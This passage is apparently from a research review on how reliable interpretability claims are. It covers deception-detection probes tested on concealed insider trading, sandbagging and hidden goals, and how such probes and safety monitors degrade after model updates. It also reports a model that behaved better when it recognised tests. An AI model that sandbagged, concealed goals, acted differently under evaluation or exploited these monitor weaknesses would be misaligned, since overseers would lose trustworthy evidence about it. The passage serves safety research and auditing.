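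They tested the probe on harder cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test (sandbagging). The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96, where chance is 0.5. It also reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at the 1% threshold. But *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports an error in the released code that sets the threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't use a threshold.

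These results support the claim that one model's activations differ along *w* under honest and deceptive instructions, and that some strategic lies produce the same difference. They don't show that the model uses *w* when it lies, or that every flagged response is a lie. Natarajan and colleagues note that such probes often flag fiction and role play.

When the model changes, a developer can keep more or less of the probe.

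| Question | Kept from the old model | Redone on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recipe work? | Training examples and method | Direction and threshold |
| Does the direction work? | Direction | Threshold |
| Does the threshold work? | Direction and threshold | Nothing |

After a model is updated, a probe's direction can still separate deceptive from honest responses even if its old threshold no longer works. For example, a probe with a threshold of 0 might score honest responses −3, −2 and −1 and deceptive ones 1, 2 and 3. If an update lowers every score by 4, the deceptive responses still rank highest and AUROC is still 1, but every score is now below the threshold, so the probe flags nothing.

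### The recipe on other models and other lies

Natarajan and colleagues used the recipe on Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten deception datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 when the prompt openly told the model to lie, but 0.374 when the model was under pressure and contradicted facts it knew, for example as a company's spokesperson. Probes trained on examples from each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain the information needed to detect deception, but training on the standard examples doesn't find the right direction.

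Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as logical or fictional truth, worked on the other kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one.

Some probes score far below chance. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on Mistral Small 3.1 24B and tested them on cases where the model falsely denies having hazardous knowledge. A logistic-regression probe scored 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at another, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing the probe's sign would give about 0.87, but only someone who already had labelled lies of this kind would know to reverse it. On Gemma 2 27B the score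 was 0.35, though the probe's training data covered more kinds of lie.

In the largest comparison of models, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When the models were prompted to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones.

They also trained 13 models to hide something. One believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. Its written reasoning mentions both the belief and the plan to deny it, which is evidence that the denial is a lie and not just a trained phrase. Cooney and colleagues found little such evidence for seven earlier families of models built to deceive, so failures to detect lies in those models are hard to interpret.

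On the 13 new models, the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe fell to chance, with a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of about 0.5. A new probe, trained on conversations that include a follow-up question about lying, reached 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning reveals the lie.

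Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better results in the same setting. They replaced the linear probe with a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens at once, and trained it on 163,016 labelled conversations. In one test, two fine-tuned models deny a hidden goal in the same words, but only one of them has it, so the text can't show which model is lying. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

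The difference between AUROC and balanced accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. With a threshold set in advance, the new probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, a balanced accuracy of about 0.95. But Hollinsworth and colleagues changed both the data and the type of probe, so their success doesn't show that the original method works on models trained to lie.

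All these studies fit new probes to each model. No published study appears to have applied the recipe to copies of one language model trained from different seeds, so some of the difference between, say, Mistral and Gemma could be ordinary variation between training runs.

### Which training choices change the verdict

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of settings, then repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how much of the variance in AUROC each setting explained.

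| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The wording of the two instructions matters most in both models. The small effect of layer choice is a less general finding, because on Gemma the researchers tried only layers 20, 25 and 31. Moustafa and colleagues compared layers further apart, at 20% and 66% of Mistral's depth. Moving to the deeper layer raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on one dataset but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on another, so there may be no single layer that suits every kind of lie.

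Better instructions help only if someone can choose them in advance. The instruction pair that did best on a small validation set raised the average AUROC on Gemma from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. To check how much of that gain was luck, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset and tested them all on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

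A probe can also fail on new lies because it has learned surface features of its training examples. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, limited probes on Llama 3.1 8B to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. With the right components, the probes did nearly as well on new datasets as probes trained on those datasets. When a language model picked the components based on examples, this closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging.

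The random seed used to fit the probe should matter less than these choices. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so the starting weights make no difference if the fitting runs to completion. The sample of training examples can still change the probe's direction, and there is little published evidence on how often a new sample would reverse the classification of a particular response.

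### Moving a direction to an unrelated model

The residual streams of retrained models differ by a nearly random rotation, so a direction copied from one to another should be useless. Nobody appears to have tested this with a deception probe. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested other probes on two unrelated models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and number of layers. The copied probes performed at chance.

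They avoided the problem by describing each activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (|g(x)| |g(aᵢ)|) )

Here g(x) joins the activations for text x from all layers into one long vector, and aᵢ is the *i*-th anchor. Both models process the same 300 or 600 anchors. Rotating a model's residual stream doesn't change the angles, so a probe trained on these angles can work on another model, even one of a different size.

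Probes for unsafe responses transferred fairly well between six models. On one dataset, AUROC was 0.949 for probes trained and tested on the same model and 0.864 for transferred probes. On another, the scores were 0.875 and 0.836. But a transferred probe for whether a mathematical answer will be correct scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.785, so the model represented the information in a form that the transferred probe could not use.

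Seeds can matter a lot in these transfers. On the first safety dataset, transfer to GPT-OSS-20B gave an average AUROC of 0.575 over three seeds, with a standard error of 0.126. Only 1.0% to 4.8% of the newer models' responses were unsafe, which is too few to distinguish a useless probe from a fairly good one.

*Rift* (2026) reports a similar transfer for deception. With 48 anchors, a probe built on Qwen detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2. The result weakened when the honest and deceptive texts had the same length, so the probe may have relied partly on length.

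### Keeping a direction after an update

Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so a direction is more likely to survive it. Most of the evidence concerns probes for harmful requests and other safety properties, not deception.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. It then tested the probes, unchanged, on two models derived from each base model, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

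*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports less reassuring results with smaller updates. Duan trained four kinds of safety probe on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then either quantised the models (stored their numbers with fewer bits) or fine-tuned them with LoRA, which learns a small correction to the weights. QLoRA applies such a correction to a quantised model.

| Update | Cases where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Cases where AUROC ended below 0.70 |
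|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three types) | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

The two studies agree more than these numbers suggest. Duan trained one probe on XSTest, the prompt set Tsatsos also used for training, in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. That probe's AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 8% of cases, compared with 36% for a probe trained on another set of harmful prompts and 57% for one that detects personal information. Whether a probe still works on a changed model therefore seems to depend on what it detects and what data it was trained on.

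Duan's percentages are also less precise than they look, because the 720 LoRA cases come from only six fine-tuned models, each tested with four kinds of probe, six layers and five samples of the training data. When Duan trained three LoRA corrections from different seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024, so the damage didn't depend on one particular seed.

In most cases the updated models still contained the information. Probes retrained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also ran unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. With this map, the personal-information probes scored between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

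There is less evidence on changes of format. Tsatsos used raw text without a chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Bakker and Louizos found that a shorter prompt changed the AUROC of transferred trivia probes by only about one percentage point. Probing a different part of the conversation had a larger effect in Duan's tests, where probes on the model's response lost 0.082 after fine-tuning and probes on the prompt lost 0.030. No published study appears to isolate the effect of a new chat template on a deception probe.

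### Why the angle between directions can mislead

A large rotation need not harm a probe, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose they have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and two probes use the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5). The ordinary cosine similarity is −24/26, or −0.92, so the probes look almost opposite. But the second axis hardly affects their scores. Ying and colleagues take this into account with

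cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. In the example this gives 99.75/100.25, or 0.995, which correctly shows that the probes nearly always agree. In Llama 3.3 70B, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes carried over between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It needs activations from the new setting, but not labels.

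*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) argues that sampling noise can also look like rotation. For example, a researcher might estimate the difference between two class averages twice in the same model, each time from 100 fresh examples per class. If the activations have 4,096 coordinates with independent noise of variance 1, and the true averages are 10 apart, the noise adds about 4,096 × 2/100 ≈ 82 to the squared length of each estimate. The expected cosine between the two estimates is then about 100/182 = 0.55, an angle of 57 degrees with no change in the model. Tsatsos used the same prompts in both models, which should cancel much of this noise.

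A probe can also keep working on a quantised model whose behaviour has become less safe. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* cites a study in which 4-bit quantisation reduced refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points while output quality held up. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports that four standard probes failed to identify the quantised models with degraded refusal. An unchanged AUROC for harmful requests shows that the model still represents the harm, but not that it still refuses.

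### Thresholds are the least portable part

Tsatsos tested both direction and threshold on benign requests that sound harmful. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. AUROC changed by at most 0.042 on the dataset containing these requests, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the rise in false alarms.

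The threshold can fail even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a similar problem with a probe that detects whether a model is complying with a request. Thresholds set for 5% false positives in one subject area typically gave 7% in another, but in the worst 5% of pairs of subject areas, the rate was above about 26%.

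Small changes in the threshold matter most when a monitor must keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified claims by AI agents, which had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed 2% false positives, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. It used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts written by Gemini, so it couldn't measure Gemini's internal state.

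### Steering vectors

A steering vector, such as Armstrong and colleagues' refusal direction, changes a model's behaviour instead of detecting it. Like a probe's direction, the vector comes from contrasting examples and depends on which ones the researcher chose.

In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the same steering vector could have very different effects on different inputs, and that on some it shifted the model's behaviour in the wrong direction. Those experiments used models that are now old. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues cite later successes and failures, and conclude that steering vectors often work less well on tasks that are related to, but different from, the one the examples came from. They recommend using steering alongside other methods.

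The best direction for detecting a property may not be the best for changing it. When Ying and colleagues steered a model along directions specific to one kind of truth, it became more confident in correct answers. Steering along the general truth direction made it slightly worse, although that direction separated true statements from false ones well on every dataset.

Some steering vectors also work on other models, as the refusal direction did. But no published study appears to measure how much a vector's effect varies across copies of one language model trained from different seeds.

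### Internal readings in developers' safety evidence

Bakker and Louizos note that developers already use activation probes to help detect misuse of publicly available models, citing work on Google's Gemini. They add that these probes can become less accurate when a model or its use changes.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) used readings of the model's internals as evidence about its alignment. The company's researchers found that features related to fake or suspicious content grew stronger during training, which suggested that the model was getting better at recognising tests. When they suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour in those tests was weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

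The suppression experiment showed that the representations affected behaviour rather than merely accompanying it, but it tested only one trained model. Researchers would have to find the representations again in a successor model, and sparse autoencoder features can also change with the autoencoder's own seed.

The reliability a reading needs depends on the claim it supports. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using a lie detector as one of several auditing tools and using it to establish with, say, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They think current detectors could plausibly serve the first use but are far from good enough for the second. Later results from Hollinsworth and colleagues bring the second use closer for hidden goals that researchers planted, but nobody has yet shown that such a probe works equally well on goals that researchers did not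 plant.

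## Robustness standards for safety-relevant claims

A developer might claim that a probe detects lies in its current model, or that every model trained the same way represents deception along a single direction. Tests on the current model could support the first claim but not the second. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors define the claim before choosing a test, and the same order makes sense for interpretability.

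### What each kind of claim has to survive

A claim about one deployed model has to hold on inputs the researcher didn't try. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine translation data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish. It might detect doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from a profession, or it might detect men, which would be harmless. A researcher can find out which by testing a sentence about a male teacher, but not by testing more sentences like those in the data.

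The claim also has to hold under other defensible analysis settings, because another competent analyst might have chosen them. If anyone will rely on the claim after the model is updated, it has to hold for the updated model too. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* suggests reassessment triggers, which are conditions that require a new audit. Fine-tuning would be a sensible trigger for a probe, because Duan's safety probes often got worse after it.

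A claim about a class of models must also hold after retraining and after any change of architecture or tokeniser that the class allows. Whoever makes the claim therefore has to say which models the class includes. For example, a claim about how models add numbers when each number is one token doesn't have to hold for models whose tokenisers split numbers into single digits.

Careless wording can make a narrow finding sound broad. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels of evidence. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the activations are associated with refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention has an effect on the tested prompts. The claim that a different activation would have stopped one particular jailbreak is counterfactual and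 needs stronger evidence. None of these results shows that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as going beyond what the method had established. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use out of habit, so it doesn't mean half the findings are wrong.

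### Why retrain a model when auditing only one?

An auditor who has to approve or reject one model may see no point in studying the models that other seeds would have produced, because users will never talk to them. Trott accepts that generalisability is not a concern for someone who only wants to describe a single model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, used readings of the model's internals as evidence about that model alone.

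A failed cross-seed test doesn't refute a claim about one model. The largest activations in Pythia-410m sit on different coordinates in each retrained version, yet ablation shows they matter in the version where they occur. A dangerous hidden goal could also be an accident of a single training run, and an auditor would want to find it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds are treating seed-specific details as noise. That can be the wrong choice for an audit of one model.

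Retrained models can still help an auditor judge an interpretability method. Nobody has a list of a large model's true mechanisms to check explanations against, so auditors need other ways to tell whether the method finds structure or produces artefacts. The table shows how to combine retraining with two checks that need less compute: repeating the analysis on one model and running it on a model with random weights.

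| Repeats on one model | Retrained models | Random weights | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Any result | Any result | The analysis is too noisy to use |
| Agree | Disagree | No such finding | The finding may be real but specific to one run |
| Agree | Agree | No such finding | Training reliably produces the structure |
| Agree | Agree | Same finding | The finding reflects the data, architecture or tool |

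The last row matters because sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for untrained models.

Results can agree across seeds and still be wrong if the same error affects every run. For example, the claim that networks combine permutations of five objects by multiplying matrices looked right on every seed, but an intervention later supported a different explanation. Cross-seed tests therefore supplement causal tests on the audited model but can't replace them.

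### How many retrainings are enough

Suppose a finding recurs in all of five independently retrained models. If the true recurrence rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in *n* attempts is *p*ⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Retrainings, all successful | Lower bound on recurrence rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.72 |
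| 25 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.94 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

A finding that replicates in five out of five retrainings could still be absent from almost half of all retrained models. With one failure, a lower bound of 0.95 on the replication rate takes 93 retrainings instead of 59, and four successes out of five give a lower bound of only 0.34.

The model in which researchers discovered a finding doesn't count as a test of whether it recurs, because they chose the finding by looking at that model. With five public models, four remain for the test, and if the finding recurs in all four, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its recurrence rate is 0.47. Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as a recurrence, because the choice of similarity threshold can change the result, as it did for universal neurons.

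The bound covers only what the seed changed. If every run used the same data in the same order, the bound doesn't cover other orders. Comparing models in pairs doesn't add evidence, because the ten pairs formed by five models still come from only five independent runs.

For measurements such as accuracy, Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which randomly resamples both the retrained models and the test examples with replacement, then recalculates the average. Repeating this many times shows how much the average could vary because of the seeds and the limited test data together. The method doesn't work for a yes-or-no finding that recurs in every retrained model, because every resample also contains only successes, making the estimated uncertainty zero. The exact formula above avoids this problem.

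An average over seeds can also be the wrong quantity to report. Say a probe recipe has AUROCs of 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 on five retrained models. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% lower bound is 0.895 for the average of all possible retrainings, but 0.873 for the next single model. A developer about to deploy one new model needs the second figure.

### When nobody can retrain the model

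Retraining even a small model 59 times takes a lot of computing. Each of Sellam and colleagues' BERT models took 4.5 days to train on 16 specialised chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, so 59 of them would take about 102,000 chip-hours. For a frontier model, even a second training run is usually infeasible.

The simplest response is to limit the claim to the model studied. Developers who want to make a broader claim can retrain smaller models with the same architecture and tokeniser, at several sizes, and check whether the finding recurs more or less often as size increases. Trott recommends using public collections such as Pythia and OLMo 2. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to predict properties of large models from small ones, as scaling laws already do for loss. No scaling law yet predicts how often a circuit or feature recurs, so results from small models are only suggestive, especially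 since agreement across seeds can vary with model size.

Developers can also repeat only the last stage of training by fine-tuning one base model with several seeds. This takes far less compute than training from scratch each time, and it tests whether a finding depends on chance in that stage. It does not test the effects of chance in earlier stages, because all the copies start from the same base model. Checkpoints from one run have the same limitation.

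Comparisons between models from different companies are useful but harder to interpret. Trott notes that the available models reflect particular research and commercial interests and are not a representative sample. Five successes on five companies' models therefore don't justify the 0.55 bound for the next model.

Researchers can run two controls without a second full training run. They can apply the method to the same architecture with random weights, and they can plant a known mechanism or hidden goal in a copy of the model and check that the method finds it. A method that misses planted goals can't support a claim that a model has none, though finding planted goals doesn't guarantee that it will find ones that arise naturally.

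### Rules for measuring agreement

The most concrete published pass mark comes from Mahale, who varied seven analysis choices on one task in GPT-2 small. The rule concerns claims that a company might file with a regulator:

1. List the analysis choices and every option that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish fixed code that turns a circuit into a claim.
3. Run the combinations and calculate π\*, the share that give the commonest claim.
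4. Accept the claim at tolerance α only if π\* ≥ 1 − α.
5. Report π\*, the disagreement rate and how many analyses each option caused to be discarded.

Mahale set tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require π\* to be at least 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The measured value was 0.411. Even the vaguest claim in the study, which had only two possible versions, reached 0.729.

This rule is practical because a regulator can apply it without deciding which analysis is correct. But the loosest tolerance, π\* = 0.80, allows a lot of disagreement. At that level, two randomly chosen analyses both produce the most common claim only 64% of the time (0.8²), and they disagree in about a third of cases. At 0.95, they disagree in about 10%.

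The rule also favours vague claims, since a claim that some attention heads are involved would pass in any setting. Claims from random circuits can pass too, because large random sets of edges always lead to the same claim, which gives π\* = 1. A standard based on this rule should therefore also require a claim to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false, and more stable than a claim from random circuits of the same size.

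Regulators could also standardise the wrong setting if they measure variation in the circuits instead of variation in the claims they care about. In Mahale's data, the combination of ablation method and altered prompt explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, and the evaluation metric explained 0.7%. Yet fixing the metric reduced disagreement between the claims more than fixing any other choice did.

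Barez and colleagues give a more general formula in their November 2026 review. Run a method with *K* seeds, let Sᵢ be the set of features or components found with seed *i*, and choose a measure of similarity between sets. Then

seed stability = Σ similarity(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) / K(K − 1), over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

Three runs with pairwise overlaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 score 0.6, as do three runs in which two agree perfectly and each overlaps the third by 0.4. The average hides the outlier in the second case, so the separate overlaps are worth reporting too. The seeds in this formula belong to the interpretability method, so a high score doesn't show that a finding survives retraining the language model. The formula can measure that too if each Sᵢ comes from a different retrained model.

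The review measures sensitivity to settings as the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average. Circuits with faithfulness of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three settings would score 0.25, where lower is better. Testing more settings can widen this range but cannot narrow it, so a more thorough analyst may get a worse score unless all analysts use the same list of settings.

For paraphrases, the review compares the effects of an intervention across different wordings of a prompt:

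consistency = 1 − variance of the effects / average squared effect

Effects of 2 and 4 have a variance of 1 and an average square of 10, so they score 0.9. Effects of 1 and −1 score 0.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to report these results alongside causal tests, coverage of the behaviour and tests of whether explanations help people. They set no passing thresholds, and they acknowledge that any threshold may lack a theoretical basis and that the full set of tests may require too many resources for large studies.

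### Benchmarks, public review and training dynamics

Shared benchmarks instead fix the analysis settings so that methods can be compared on equal terms. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), supplies fixed tasks, models and altered prompts. It also has a private test set, which for the "John and Mary" task contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

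They measure faithfulness *f* at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, so that the result doesn't depend on one size, and calculate two areas. The first is the area under *f*, which is larger for circuits that do the task well. The second is the area between *f* and 1, which grows with any departure from the full model. If *f* is 1.2 over half the range of sizes and 0.8 over the other half, the first area is 1.0, the same as if *f* were 1 throughout, but the second is 0.2. The second area is the better choice for someone who wants to know what the model does.

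SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vector at finding where a model stores a variable, so a benchmark can show that a popular method adds nothing on a given task. A high score still doesn't show that a circuit would survive other settings, because everyone on the leaderboard uses the same settings. Stability may nonetheless improve the score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, found that combining methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well for finding circuits.

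Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want to change how researchers check one another's work. Their main example is the dispute over whether networks multiply matrices or test coset membership. The two opposing papers had both passed peer review, and a third was needed to reconcile them. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, which researchers would use to develop shared guidelines. Software would also trace each claim to its supporting experiments and assumptions, and warn researchers when one of these failed. It could have alerted everyone relying on the 96% detection rate for deception probes once Cooney and colleagues found the code error.

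The proposal is still a plan, and the platform has no established community of users. Lan and colleagues advise against trusting an audit system before people have tested it in practice. Their sample guidelines, such as trying several sets of altered prompts and running the method on random models, are sensible but don't specify how much agreement is enough.

Automated review could reduce the work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that checks whether a study's code supports its conclusions, whether the results replicate and whether they extend to other models or data. The agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset. If one success were enough to pass, a finding with a 20% chance of seeming to transfer on each attempt would pass 49% of the time. The agent's report should therefore include the failed attempts.

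Biderman and colleagues call on researchers to study how training produces mechanisms, because they think checking finished models is not enough. Their example is neurons that respond to only one class of output. These once looked like a promising route to interpretability, but later studies found that they harm performance and are left over from early training. Biderman and colleagues measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, intervene when training goes wrong and eventually design training to produce the property. Predicting a mechanism before a model is trained would be a stronger test than finding it again afterwards, though few interpretability findings are precise enough to be tested this way.

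### Whether usefulness is the better test

Some researchers doubt that stable explanations should be the goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for a safety problem. The team would try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes judging interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field.

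This argument is strong when the product is a monitor. A lie detector can work without a unique explanation, and a perfectly reproducible direction is of little use if it misses lies. Comparing a probe with a simple baseline can also show that the baseline works better, which agreement across seeds can't show. In Cooney and colleagues' tests on models trained to hide something, for example, a language model that read the written reasoning outperformed the probes.

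Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task is weak evidence of success at the real goal unless it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail the goal. For example, deception probes built with the standard recipe detected lies the model was openly instructed to tell almost perfectly, but did worse than chance on lies told under pressure. Lan and colleagues add that someone still has to define what "works" means and check whether the benchmark resembled actual use.

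When researchers can label the right answers, performance on new kinds of input is the better test of a method, and its explanations don't need to be stable. But nobody has labelled examples of the naturally arising hidden goals that auditors most want to rule out. Auditors have to rely on indirect evidence for these goals, so the stability of the method matters much more.

### What the EU AI Act requires

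Mahale presents circuit analysis as an obvious source for the documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation for a high-risk system must contain. In the European Commission's text, point 2(b) covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", along with design choices and what the system optimises for. Point 2(e) covers human oversight, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs.

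Neither point requires an account of the model's internal mechanisms. A provider could describe a system's general logic from its design and training, and could use instructions or confidence scores to help deployers interpret an output. The annex doesn't mention circuits, features or activations. Mahale quotes the key phrases of both points from the consolidated text of July 2026, and the wording is the same.

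Article 86(1), which Mahale also quotes, gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements, but it doesn't require a circuit-level explanation either.

The annex would still matter if a provider relied on interpretability evidence. Point 2(g) requires documentation of testing procedures and metrics, along with signed, dated test reports, and point 6 requires a description of relevant changes over the system's life. A provider who filed a probe's results as evidence of robustness would arguably have to document how it tested the probe. The annex sets no required level of agreement between analysts, so Mahale's pass marks are a proposal, not a legal standard.

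### Tests for each kind of claim

The table matches claims to tests. Recommendations marked "Synthesis" come from weighing the evidence on retraining, architecture and analysis settings rather than from a published proposal. A claim about a class of models also has to pass the relevant tests for single models.

| Claim | Tests | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| This monitor works on this model | New kinds of input; simple baselines | Detection and false-alarm rates for each kind of input, at a threshold set in advance | Baselines: *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*; the rest: synthesis |
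| This part of the model produces this behaviour | Ablation; other defensible settings; paraphrases; random parts of equal size | π\*, disagreement rate, causal effects and results for random parts | Mahale; Barez and colleagues; π\* for random parts: synthesis |
| This finding survives an update | The old direction and the old threshold, tested separately on the new model | Both results, the model versions and what triggers a retest | Triggers: *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*; the rest: synthesis |
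| This model has no such mechanism | Copies with the mechanism planted; several analysis seeds | Share of planted cases found, and how they differ from natural ones | Synthesis |
| Models trained this way share this property | Retraining from new seeds; a pass rule fixed in advance | Successes, attempts, lower bound and what each seed changed | Retraining: Sellam and colleagues; the rest: synthesis |
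| Language models in general share this property | Changes of normalisation, activation function and tokeniser, with several seeds for each | Results for every design, including failures | Synthesis |
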